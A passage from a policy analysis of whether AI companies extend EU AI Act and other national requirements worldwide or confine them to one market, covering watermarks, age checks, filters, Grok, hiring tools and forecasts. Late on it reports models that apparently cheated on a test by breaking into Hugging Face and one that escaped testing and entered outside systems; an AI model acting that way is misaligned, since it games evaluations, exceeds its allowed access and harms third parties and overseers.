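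A developer that excludes Europeans could also lose the EU's exemption for open-source models. Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let anyone obtain the model, and checks on users must not unfairly discriminate by country of origin. Losing the exemption would matter if the exclusion failed and the model counted as being on the EU market anyway. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption under any licence.

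Licence terms do even less to keep a developer outside the American state laws. SB 53 applies because a company has trained a frontier model, so it still applies if the licence forbids Californians to download the model. New York's act covers a model that is "operating" in the state, and a downloaded copy on a computer in Brooklyn arguably is, even if the licence forbids it. Anyone forecasting that a developer will "withhold" a downloadable model from a market should therefore specify whether the licence will exclude people there, the download page will block them, or no business there will offer the model.

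## AI requirements that can be switched on by market

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can treat users in two countries differently without changing the model's weights, because other software usually handles the user's message and the model's answer. An input filter may block the message before it reaches the model. The developer also adds written instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the model how to behave. An output filter checks the answer, another program may add a watermark, and the app or website displays the result. The developer can make any of these depend on the user's country.

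Deployment-level requirements govern how a company offers or uses a model, and most affect only these outer pieces. Splitting is therefore technically easy, and whether a firm does it depends mainly on what applying the requirement in other markets would cost. Splitting is harder when the law protects people whose location the firm can't determine.

### When the EU's rules apply

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that most of the transparency duties kept their original date.

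| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The Act's original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden marks, for systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
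| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that is on the EU market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until the provider significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A company could therefore keep selling its 2027 hiring tool in Europe for years while selling newer ones elsewhere, none of which followed the EU's rules.

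### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A company can comply with a line of text in the chat window or a sentence at the start of a phone call. It can give this notice only to users in the EU, with little effect elsewhere, because the notice matters only to the person in the conversation.

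Alex Engler, writing for Brookings while the Act was still a draft, expected websites to show the notice worldwide. He argued that adding it is trivial, so companies wouldn't build a separate chatbot for Europeans. He was less sure about phone apps, since many companies already publish different apps for different countries.

But a company can hide one line of text without building a separate chatbot. Cookie consent notices are also easy to add, and Smeets and colleagues found that many American sites showed them to Europeans but not to Canadians. Websites lose advertising data by showing those notices, whereas an airline loses almost nothing by admitting that its assistant is a machine. Engler is therefore probably right about customer service. A companion app has more to lose if its users prefer to forget that they are talking to software, so it is more likely to show the notice only where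 the law requires it. California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026, so a notice there may not be voluntary.

### Labels and watermarks

Article 50 also requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate in a machine-readable way (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Under a separate duty, a company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the deepfake is artificial.

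Firms can easily confine the visible label to one market. An advertising agency can add a caption to the German version of a video and leave it off the Brazilian one. If someone copies the Brazilian version and posts it in Germany, it will appear there without the caption.

A hidden mark can be a note in the file's metadata or a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. For text, software can slightly favour some words over equally suitable ones, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find. The provider adds these marks during or after generation, so it could switch them on only for users in Europe.

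Image providers have good reasons to mark their output in every market. An unmarked picture made in Chile can appear in Germany an hour later, which may bring its provider under the AI Act. Marking everything also helps a company recognise its own images and keep them out of future training data. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and California has passed a law requiring hidden marks from large providers, so an unmarked version would serve a shrinking set of markets.

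Text may turn out differently because users may object to the mark. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users in an OpenAI survey said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. The objection doesn't seem to be about quality, since Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked text in a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, described in *Nature* the same year. People who pass off AI text as their own have a reason to avoid a watermark. If enough customers object, a provider could save money by watermarking text only in the EU, where its rivals must do the same.

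### Age checks

The AI Act has no general duty to check users' ages, but other laws do. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, requires "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from pornography, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. A company usually adds a sign-up step in which the user shows an identity document or scans their face. The company then records on the account whether the user is an adult.

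The total cost of age checks and the number of people who give up both grow with the number of users, which favours running checks only in the strict market. If a check cost 50 cents, extending it to 300 million users elsewhere would cost $150 million, before counting lost customers. But children can get around a national check with a VPN, and a company has to decide how to treat accounts opened in another country. One worldwide system could become more attractive with a cheaper method, such as estimating age from how someone uses the service, or with lawsuits over harm to teenagers in countries without the rule.

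A platform can also have an age check that doesn't work reliably. Ofcom found that some accounts on X could see age-restricted pornography without proving their age, though only under specific conditions. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is also concerned about whether X's checks work. Its *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announced a formal inquiry in September.

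### Filters on requests and answers

Filters are usually smaller AI models that sort text or images into categories, such as instructions for violence. A company can block a category in one country, or lower the score needed to block something there. Social media companies have long removed posts country by country. In May, Ofcom (2026) published commitments by X to withhold accounts run by banned terrorist organisations from users in Britain. Ofcom said X's targets for handling reported content would give British users some of the strongest protections on the platform worldwide, so it evidently didn't expect X to apply them everywhere.

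A filter by country works less well when the developer sells other businesses access to its model. If a Canadian company builds a chatbot on the model and offers it in Germany, the developer's servers receive requests from a computer in Canada. The developer then has to rely on its contract with the company or filter everything the company sends.

Each filter setting needs tests in several languages, which can favour using a single version everywhere. But a filter that catches more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. A company may accept one strict setting for material that few customers want, such as instructions for making explosives. It is less likely to for political speech or sexual content, where laws differ widely and the customers it turns away may pay for another service.

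### One Chinese model under several content rules

Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that undermines state power or national unity. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model as an app and as weights that anyone could download. WIRED tested the app, a copy hosted by the American company Together AI, and a copy on its own computer.

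The app refused questions about subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Sometimes it deleted an answer it had begun, which suggests that DeepSeek was running a filter outside the model. The other two copies had no such filter and answered more freely, but some of their answers still followed the Chinese government's line, evidently because DeepSeek had trained that tendency into the weights.

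DeepSeek was therefore applying Chinese restrictions to American users of its app, although the chatbot regulations covered only services in China. This looks like levelling up, but to a censorship rule. Other Chinese laws may also have influenced DeepSeek, and a company based in Hangzhou has reason to avoid embarrassing its government anywhere. It was technically possible to restrict only some users. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2016 that WeChat applied keyword censorship only to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. The censorship continued even if the user later switched to a foreign number.

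Companies outside China could drop DeepSeek's filter by hosting the model themselves. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity went further and trained a copy to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Anyone forecasting a downloadable model's behaviour therefore has to specify the company that serves it as well as the country.

### Banned uses

The AI Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025. For example, employers can't use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sells call-centre software can switch that feature off for an office in Dublin and leave it on in Denver. To level up, it would have to give up all its income from the feature. Engler expected the bans to stay mostly within the EU, and the earlier profit calculation suggests the same. A company whose only product is banned will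 probably leave the EU market.

The newer ban on "nudification" is harder to classify because it also covers general image generators. Providers may not offer a system in the EU that can readily produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results.

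The provider's choice among these safeguards affects whether customers outside Europe are protected too. Removing sexual images from the training data gives every customer the safer model, whereas the provider can add a filter for Europe alone.

### What X changed in Grok

X's January 2026 restrictions on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show how hard it can be to tell splitting from levelling up. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok: a public account on X that replies to people's posts, a chat function inside X, and a separate app and website. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit pictures they found on X, and many used Grok to make real people in photographs appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a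 campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The companies responded in stages. DW quotes X's statement of 14 January, and the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a later letter from the companies' lawyers.

| Date | Restriction, by the companies' account | Where | Which versions of Grok |
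|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | No editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing | Everywhere | The public account |
| 14 January | No generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Where it is illegal | The public account and the chat inside X |
| By 20 January | Limits on generating images of real people in revealing clothing | "Globally" | The public account, the chat inside X and the website |

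X announced two blocks in its statement of 14 January. It said the public account would no longer make such edits for any user, including paying subscribers. Only the other block, on generating images, depended on location, and TechSpot names Britain as one place where it applied. X also limited all image creation and editing through the public account to paying subscribers, according to Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

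If the lawyers' letter is accurate, X announced separate rules for different countries and abandoned them within a week. This would make sense, since X would otherwise have had to work out in which countries a bikini picture was illegal. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*), and a team that small would struggle to maintain separate rules for many countries. But xAI and X were defending a lawsuit when their lawyers wrote the letter, so they had good reason to describe the safeguards as broadly as possible.

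The safeguards didn't always work. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had still been able to make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X. On 9 March, three days after the date of the lawyers' letter, the Dutch foundation Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam court ruled on 26 March that the companies hadn't shown that their measures worked. It also questioned why the measures seemed to cover the website but not the separate app.

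Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar conclusion in June. He accepted that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but found they hadn't shown that these worked, and treated the complaint as unresolved. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the companies refused his recommendation to suspend the tool and that he has no power to force them. Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, and Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the European Commission hadn't decided its case. X's three annual risk reports to the EU had never mentioned Grok as a risk, so they wouldn't have helped anyone check what X had done.

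The court and the Canadian commissioner asked whether the safeguards worked, not whether they worked equally well everywhere. To test that, someone would have to send Grok the same photograph and request from Amsterdam and from a country where such images are legal, then compare the results. On present evidence, X levelled up in its public statements but may not have done so in practice.

The Dutch order also shows why a geofence may not be enough. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order forbids xAI to produce or distribute images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A user's network address doesn't show where the person in the photograph lives, so a geofence around the Netherlands wouldn't stop someone in Brazil from uploading a picture of a woman who lives in Utrecht.

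Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI can't offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the victims live. DutchNews.nl (2026) reads the order as covering only images of Dutch residents that people spread in the Netherlands. If Offlimits is right, a worldwide block is the only practical way for xAI to obey the order, so the block would no longer count as voluntary.

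X's announced restrictions also go further than the EU's new ban in one respect. The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so a picture of someone in a bikini would usually be allowed under it. X could therefore drop its bikini rule without breaking the ban, though such pictures might still break privacy law. Anyone forecasting what Grok will allow should specify whether they mean nudity or revealing clothes, and which version of Grok.

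### Hiring tools and other high-risk uses

The AI Act's high-risk duties affect several parts of a system, and a company can confine some parts to one market more easily than others. Suppose a software company sells employers in Europe and the United States a tool that ranks job applicants.

- **Risk management.** The company has to identify how the tool could harm people, reduce those risks and keep checking. If both markets use the same model, Americans benefit from much of this work. If they use different models, the company can skip it for the American ones.
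- **Logging.** The tool has to record its operation automatically. Once the company has written that function, leaving it on everywhere costs little more than storage. But American applicants who sue for discrimination could demand the logs, which gives the company a reason to switch them off.
- **Human oversight.** The company has to design the tool so that a recruiter can understand and overrule it, and the employer has to assign trained people to do so. The screen that lets recruiters overrule the ranking can be the same everywhere, while the employer pays for the extra staff time only in Europe.
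- **Conformity assessment.** Before selling the tool, the company has to check it against the Act's requirements and declare that it complies. For hiring tools it does this itself, without an outside inspector. The declaration has no legal use in the United States.

An American employer might have the same screen and logs as a German one but let the software reject applicants without human review. Comparing the two versions of the software would not reveal this difference.

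### Engler's argument about platforms

Engler argues that the high-risk rules will spread through AI in globally connected platforms. His main example is LinkedIn, whose algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement and which candidates a recruiter sees. These algorithms learn from the behaviour of users worldwide, so he thinks it would be hard to separate a European model from the rest. If LinkedIn changed its models or documentation for the EU, the change would probably apply everywhere.

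A company that builds hiring tools for individual employers, by contrast, already makes separate models for different jobs, languages and regions, often with local data. Engler expects it to follow the AI Act fully only for the European models. It might keep logs everywhere because they are cheap and useful, but spend less on testing, data cleaning and human oversight where no regulator will check. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, his shorter version of the argument, adds that running two software processes is easier than building two conveyor belts.

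Whether a company applies an EU requirement everywhere depends largely on the cost of running a separate process, or pipeline, for other markets. Suppose a hiring company has 200 models outside the EU. (The figures are invented.) Keeping logs for each costs $1,000 a year, or $200,000 in total, while maintaining and testing a version without logs would cost $300,000, so the company keeps logs everywhere. Full testing and oversight would cost $40,000 per model, or $8 million in total. A separate, lighter process for the non-EU models would cost $2.5 million a year, including the legal and reputational risk, so the company uses the lighter process outside the EU.

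A smaller rival with 20 models outside the EU would pay $800,000 to apply full testing and oversight to all of them. If the second process still cost $2.5 million, the rival would level up because doing so would be cheaper. Engler's distinction between platforms and local tools therefore does not account for the effect of size that Frankenreiter predicted.

In predicting that platforms will level up, Engler emphasises how hard it would be to split LinkedIn's models. The calculation suggests that levelling up may also be very cheap. Many high-risk duties impose a cost for each model, so a platform with one worldwide model pays that cost once and saves almost nothing by leaving the rest of the world out.

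That reasoning fails when complying costs more with each added user or reduces revenue. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed or recommendations that don't depend on profiling the user. TikTok and Meta announced such options for users in Europe rather than worldwide, although both run globally connected platforms. LinkedIn also treated regions differently in 2024, when it began using members' data to train generative AI models but initially left out members in the European Economic Area. The LinkedIn example weakens the general claim that a connected platform can't be divided by region, but it doesn't disprove Engler's point about LinkedIn's hiring algorithms, because generative models aren't the ones that rank candidates.

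Software for managing employees falls between the two types. A multinational employer may want one system for staff in Paris and Chicago, and at least the Paris part would then have to comply with the EU's rules. Engler thinks the supplier might follow those rules everywhere so that customers can use the software without restriction, or might charge more for use in Europe. The higher price would let the supplier recover the cost of a separate European version.

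Engler also expects the rules to spread to AI inside physical products, because factories save money by making one design. He adds that foreign manufacturers and governments will help shape the technical standards, so the result won't be purely European. His argument about factories is strongest for hardware. If a maker can update the AI software after sale, it can restrict a feature in Europe alone, as Tesla did with Autopilot.

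### Which requirements firms can confine to one market

The expected outcomes below are judgements about a firm that stays in the strict market and has a free choice elsewhere.

| Requirement | Layer | Ease of separation | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Deployment | Easy | Level up for ordinary chatbots; split for companion apps |
| Visible deepfake label | Deployment | Easy | Split |
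| Hidden mark in images, audio and video | Deployment | Easy to switch, but files cross borders | Level up |
| Hidden mark in text | Deployment | Easy | Split if users object |
| Age check by document or face scan | Deployment | Easy | Split |
| Filter required by local speech law | Deployment | Easy, except through other businesses | Split |
| Block on sexual images of real people | Deployment or model | Hard if the law protects people by where they live | Level up, perhaps with gaps |
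| Ban on a profitable use | Deployment | Easy | Split, or withhold if it is the whole product |
| Risk management for a high-risk use | Deployment | Hard for a shared model, easy for local ones | Level up on platforms; split for large suppliers of local tools |
| Logging | Deployment | Easy | Level up unless lawsuits are a worry |
| Human oversight | Deployment | Easy | Same software, extra staff only where required |
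| Conformity assessment | Deployment | Easy | Strict market only |
| Filtering training data | Model | Hard | Level up if the model stays useful |
| Training a model to refuse | Model | Moderate | Depends on demand |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Model | Not useful to separate | Level up |
| Model documentation | Model | Easy unless public | Strict market only unless public |
| Securing weights | Developer | Not useful to separate | Level up |
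| Safety framework | Developer | Moderate | Mostly level up |
| Incident reports | Developer | Easy | Strict market only |
| Outside audits | Developer | Moderate | Limited to what the law requires |
| Limits on internal use | Developer | Moderate | Depends on the law's reach |

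## What was forecast for AI firms and what they have done

Most published forecasts about the AI Act concern its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecasts. Companies' actions so far mostly concern chatbots and the large models behind them. Companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe, usually because of privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act. They have also applied many safeguards worldwide, but often because a law already covered their conduct everywhere or because they had adopted the safeguards before any law required them.

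### What the forecasters expected

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worked from the Commission's first draft of the Act and rated each type of rule in words rather than percentages. They thought levelling up was likely for AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, and plausible for software that manages workers. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, because companies tend to build those systems for one country or region.

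They also expected companies to extend some duties, including risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, more readily than others. They expected the bans to have little effect outside Europe. The draft had no specific rules for large general-purpose models, but they foresaw that the EU might add some. They expected companies to level up on some of these models if compliance meant training them differently.

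Their optimism rested partly on the GDPR, whose effect on companies abroad they called "robust". They cited a Princeton student's 2019 thesis, which found that 58 percent of popular websites let Americans both delete their data and move it elsewhere. Frankenreiter found that only 10 of 150 American sites promised Americans most of the GDPR requirements he checked. The two studies counted different things, but a forecaster who started from the lower figure would have expected the AI Act to have less effect abroad.

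In a 2022 analysis for Brookings, Engler predicted a more limited effect, mainly on regulated products, international platforms and chatbot notices. He also warned that predicting how companies would react was "quite risky".

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) agreed that the Act would probably spread, but thought this could do harm. The EU wrote the Act as a product safety law, and such laws treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but less well for discrimination or surveillance, where the harm may be hard to measure or build up from many small intrusions. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn broad principles into technical requirements. If other countries copied this model, people there might get weaker protection of their rights than the EU wanted to promote.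 The EU would then find it harder to fix the problem by treaty.

Later writers doubted that the Act would spread much. Crum expected governments to learn from one another's experiments, with the EU as one participant among many. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, though Peru had already passed laws similar to the EU's. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others had chosen lighter rules. South Korea's law used the EU's language of risk but capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000.

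Bologa's count has changed a little. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and in December 2025 Vietnam passed a law that also sorts AI systems by risk. The count covers only the actions of governments, not companies.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The first big test of how an AI company responds to a strict European regulator came before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day. In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

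OpenAI applied its changes to different groups of people.

| Change in April 2023 | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| A setting that keeps a user's conversations out of training | Worldwide |
| A form for objecting to the use of one's personal data in training, open even to people who had never used ChatGPT | Europe |
| A page asking returning users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent | Italy |

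OpenAI therefore withheld ChatGPT for a month, then levelled up on one change and split on the other two. The GDPR did not require OpenAI to offer the setting to Americans. OpenAI announced the setting three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, which suggests that the order at least sped up its release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer it. Many employers worried that staff were pasting confidential material into ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced a planned business version on the same day as the setting. A setting that reassures customers everywhere is worth more to OpenAI than a form for objections, which it has to process one at a time.

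The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had much less European business to lose than OpenAI, responded differently when the Garante questioned it in January 2025. It said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the Garante ordered a block.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU months after they launched them elsewhere.

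| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None in the launch announcement |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | European regulation, after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
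| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The Digital Markets Act (DMA) |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | No licence for people or companies based in the EU | Open-ended | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Planned for late 2026 | No date | Open-ended | The DMA |

Many other AI products reach Europe on the day they are released, so these cases don't show how often companies delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and offered it to Europeans at once.

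None of the reasons in the table mentions the AI Act specifically, although Meta's complaint about regulation may have included it. In the newest case, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that Europeans would get the new version of Siri on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. The AI Act does not distinguish between an assistant on a phone and one on a laptop. The EU has applied the DMA's special duties to the operating systems for iPhones and iPads, but not to the one for Macs. This pattern fits Apple's explanation that the DMA was the obstacle.

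The Commission disputes that the DMA required the delay. Its spokesman said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from launching new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The two sides mostly agree about what Apple proposed. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and open the same functions to rival assistants over 18 months, through an intermediary that would control what those assistants could do on the phone. Apple called this a safe way to comply, while the Commission called it a request for an exemption. Apple could have launched if it had given rivals equal access from the start, but it said this would expose users' messages, files and purchases to assistants that attackers could hijack.

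Apple predicted in 2025 that its list of delayed features would grow, and the latest addition is much more important than iPhone Mirroring. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that Apple has given no timeline for this delay. The first delay lasted five months, but that is a poor basis for predicting the length of the second while Apple and the Commission still disagree about what the law requires.

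### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025, companies could publicly choose whether to sign the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, and all the large companies from the first announcement were still on it.

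| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign don't get the legal certainty that signatories do. The source for the Chinese companies' absence from the signatories is an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

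Signing the code isn't levelling up, because the Act binds Meta as much as Google when they offer a model in Europe. Signatories were also likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines in return, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Market share helps explain why American companies signed and Chinese ones didn't. American chatbots get more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03 percent, according to Nagrath. The possible fines matter too, because the EU calculates them from a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue in 2025 was $281.7 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 percent under the rules for general-purpose models would be about $8.5 billion. Microsoft expected its entire AI business to bring in $13 billion a year. Companies therefore have a strong reason to obey the Act in Europe,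 but these figures are little evidence of whether they will follow it elsewhere.

### Safeguards that companies chose before the law

The leading signatories' safety frameworks apply worldwide, but the EU did little to bring that about. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The frameworks generally tie safeguards to what a model can do, wherever the customer lives.

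In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to stop it from helping with biological and other weapons. Anthropic added these safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a danger level defined in the company's own policy. The EU's duties for such models began three months later, and California hadn't yet passed SB 53. Anthropic would have adopted these safeguards without either law.

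Hidden marks in images have a similar history. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. Google released its SynthID watermark the following month, and OpenAI began adding labels to image metadata in early 2024. The EU's marking duty began in August 2026. Marked images found in Brazil in 2027 may therefore result from decisions companies made years before the duty applied.

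California's SB 53 changed the legal status of the frameworks more than it changed which companies had one. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document. Forecasters can therefore see which promises the company treats as legal duties. Anthropic can drop the others more easily, and in February 2026 it removed from the voluntary policy a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

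A published framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The disputed rule applied in every market, so comparing the model's European and American versions wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI broke it.

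### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The procedures for inspecting models and opening cases, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. By early September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory step under the AI Act, according to MLex (2026).

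OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests because of incidents that summer. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and got into three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's requests to developers of the most advanced models included a question about whether they ran models in environments the models couldn't escape.

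On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models getting out of control. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

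The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but lawmakers didn't say whether it applies when a model escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real system. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

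A company needs to find out what a model can do before selling it, and the exemption would mean little if every failed test broke the law. But the attacked organisations suffered the same harm that a released model would have caused. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that developers must address, so the Commission could argue that a developer that let a model escape hadn't assessed that risk properly.

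The exemption also depends on whether the models were already on sale. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, but The Next Web says one of them was the company's flagship, Sol. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may come under the Act when they publish a model alongside a paper. If the exemption is read broadly, a university group could have more legal duties for a small model it shared online than OpenAI has for a powerful one it did not release.

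Even if the Commission wins this argument, its powers have limits. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest enforcement tool. But Stan lists restricting market access among the office's powers. Both are partly right, because the Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission also has to consider President Trump, who threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under the DMA.

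The European Commission's power to demand access to AI models may still have influenced companies before it took effect. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed in June 2026. The Commission could have demanded access starting that August.

A company can't usefully improve its test environments for Europe alone, since an escaped model can attack a server in any country. If the Commission's reading of the Act prevails, companies that improve containment will be complying with an extraterritorial rule. If the exemption holds, the improvements will be voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have good reason to make them, because neither wants its models breaking into other companies' systems.

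### Rival standards in the United States

The US government has started to set standards for the same companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

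Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code, and xAI had signed only one chapter of it. But both agreed to the White House's terms, which suggests that they didn't oppose voluntary safety commitments in general. They may have thought the American terms easier to meet, or cared more about pleasing their own government.

The accord will make the EU's influence harder to measure. Suppose OpenAI has an outside auditor for all its models in early 2027. The accord asks for one, Illinois will require one a year later, and the EU's Code calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models. The audit could be credited to the EU only if it included something that only the EU requires. Stan notes that American companies now face demands in both America and Europe to have their models reviewed before release, with different thresholds and deadlines.

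The accord's 31 December deadline will test whether companies do what they have promised. It doesn't test levelling up either, because the commitments are American and voluntary. It will be worth checking in January whether each company has named an auditor, and whether that auditor can examine all of the company's models or only some.

The federal government has tried to stop the states from setting their own AI standards. A budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the 2026 Senate draft would override the state rules for frontier models.

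If Congress passed such a law, researchers could compare what developers did for their US-only models before and after the state laws stopped applying.

### How the forecasts have done so far

| Forecast | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling up for AI in regulated products | Siegmann and Anderljung; Brookings | Untested until August 2028 |
| Levelling up on risk management and record-keeping for high-risk uses | Siegmann and Anderljung | Untested until December 2027 |
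| Little levelling up for credit scoring | Siegmann and Anderljung | Untested until December 2027 |
| Strong effect on platforms, weak effect on local systems | Brookings | Untested until December 2027 |
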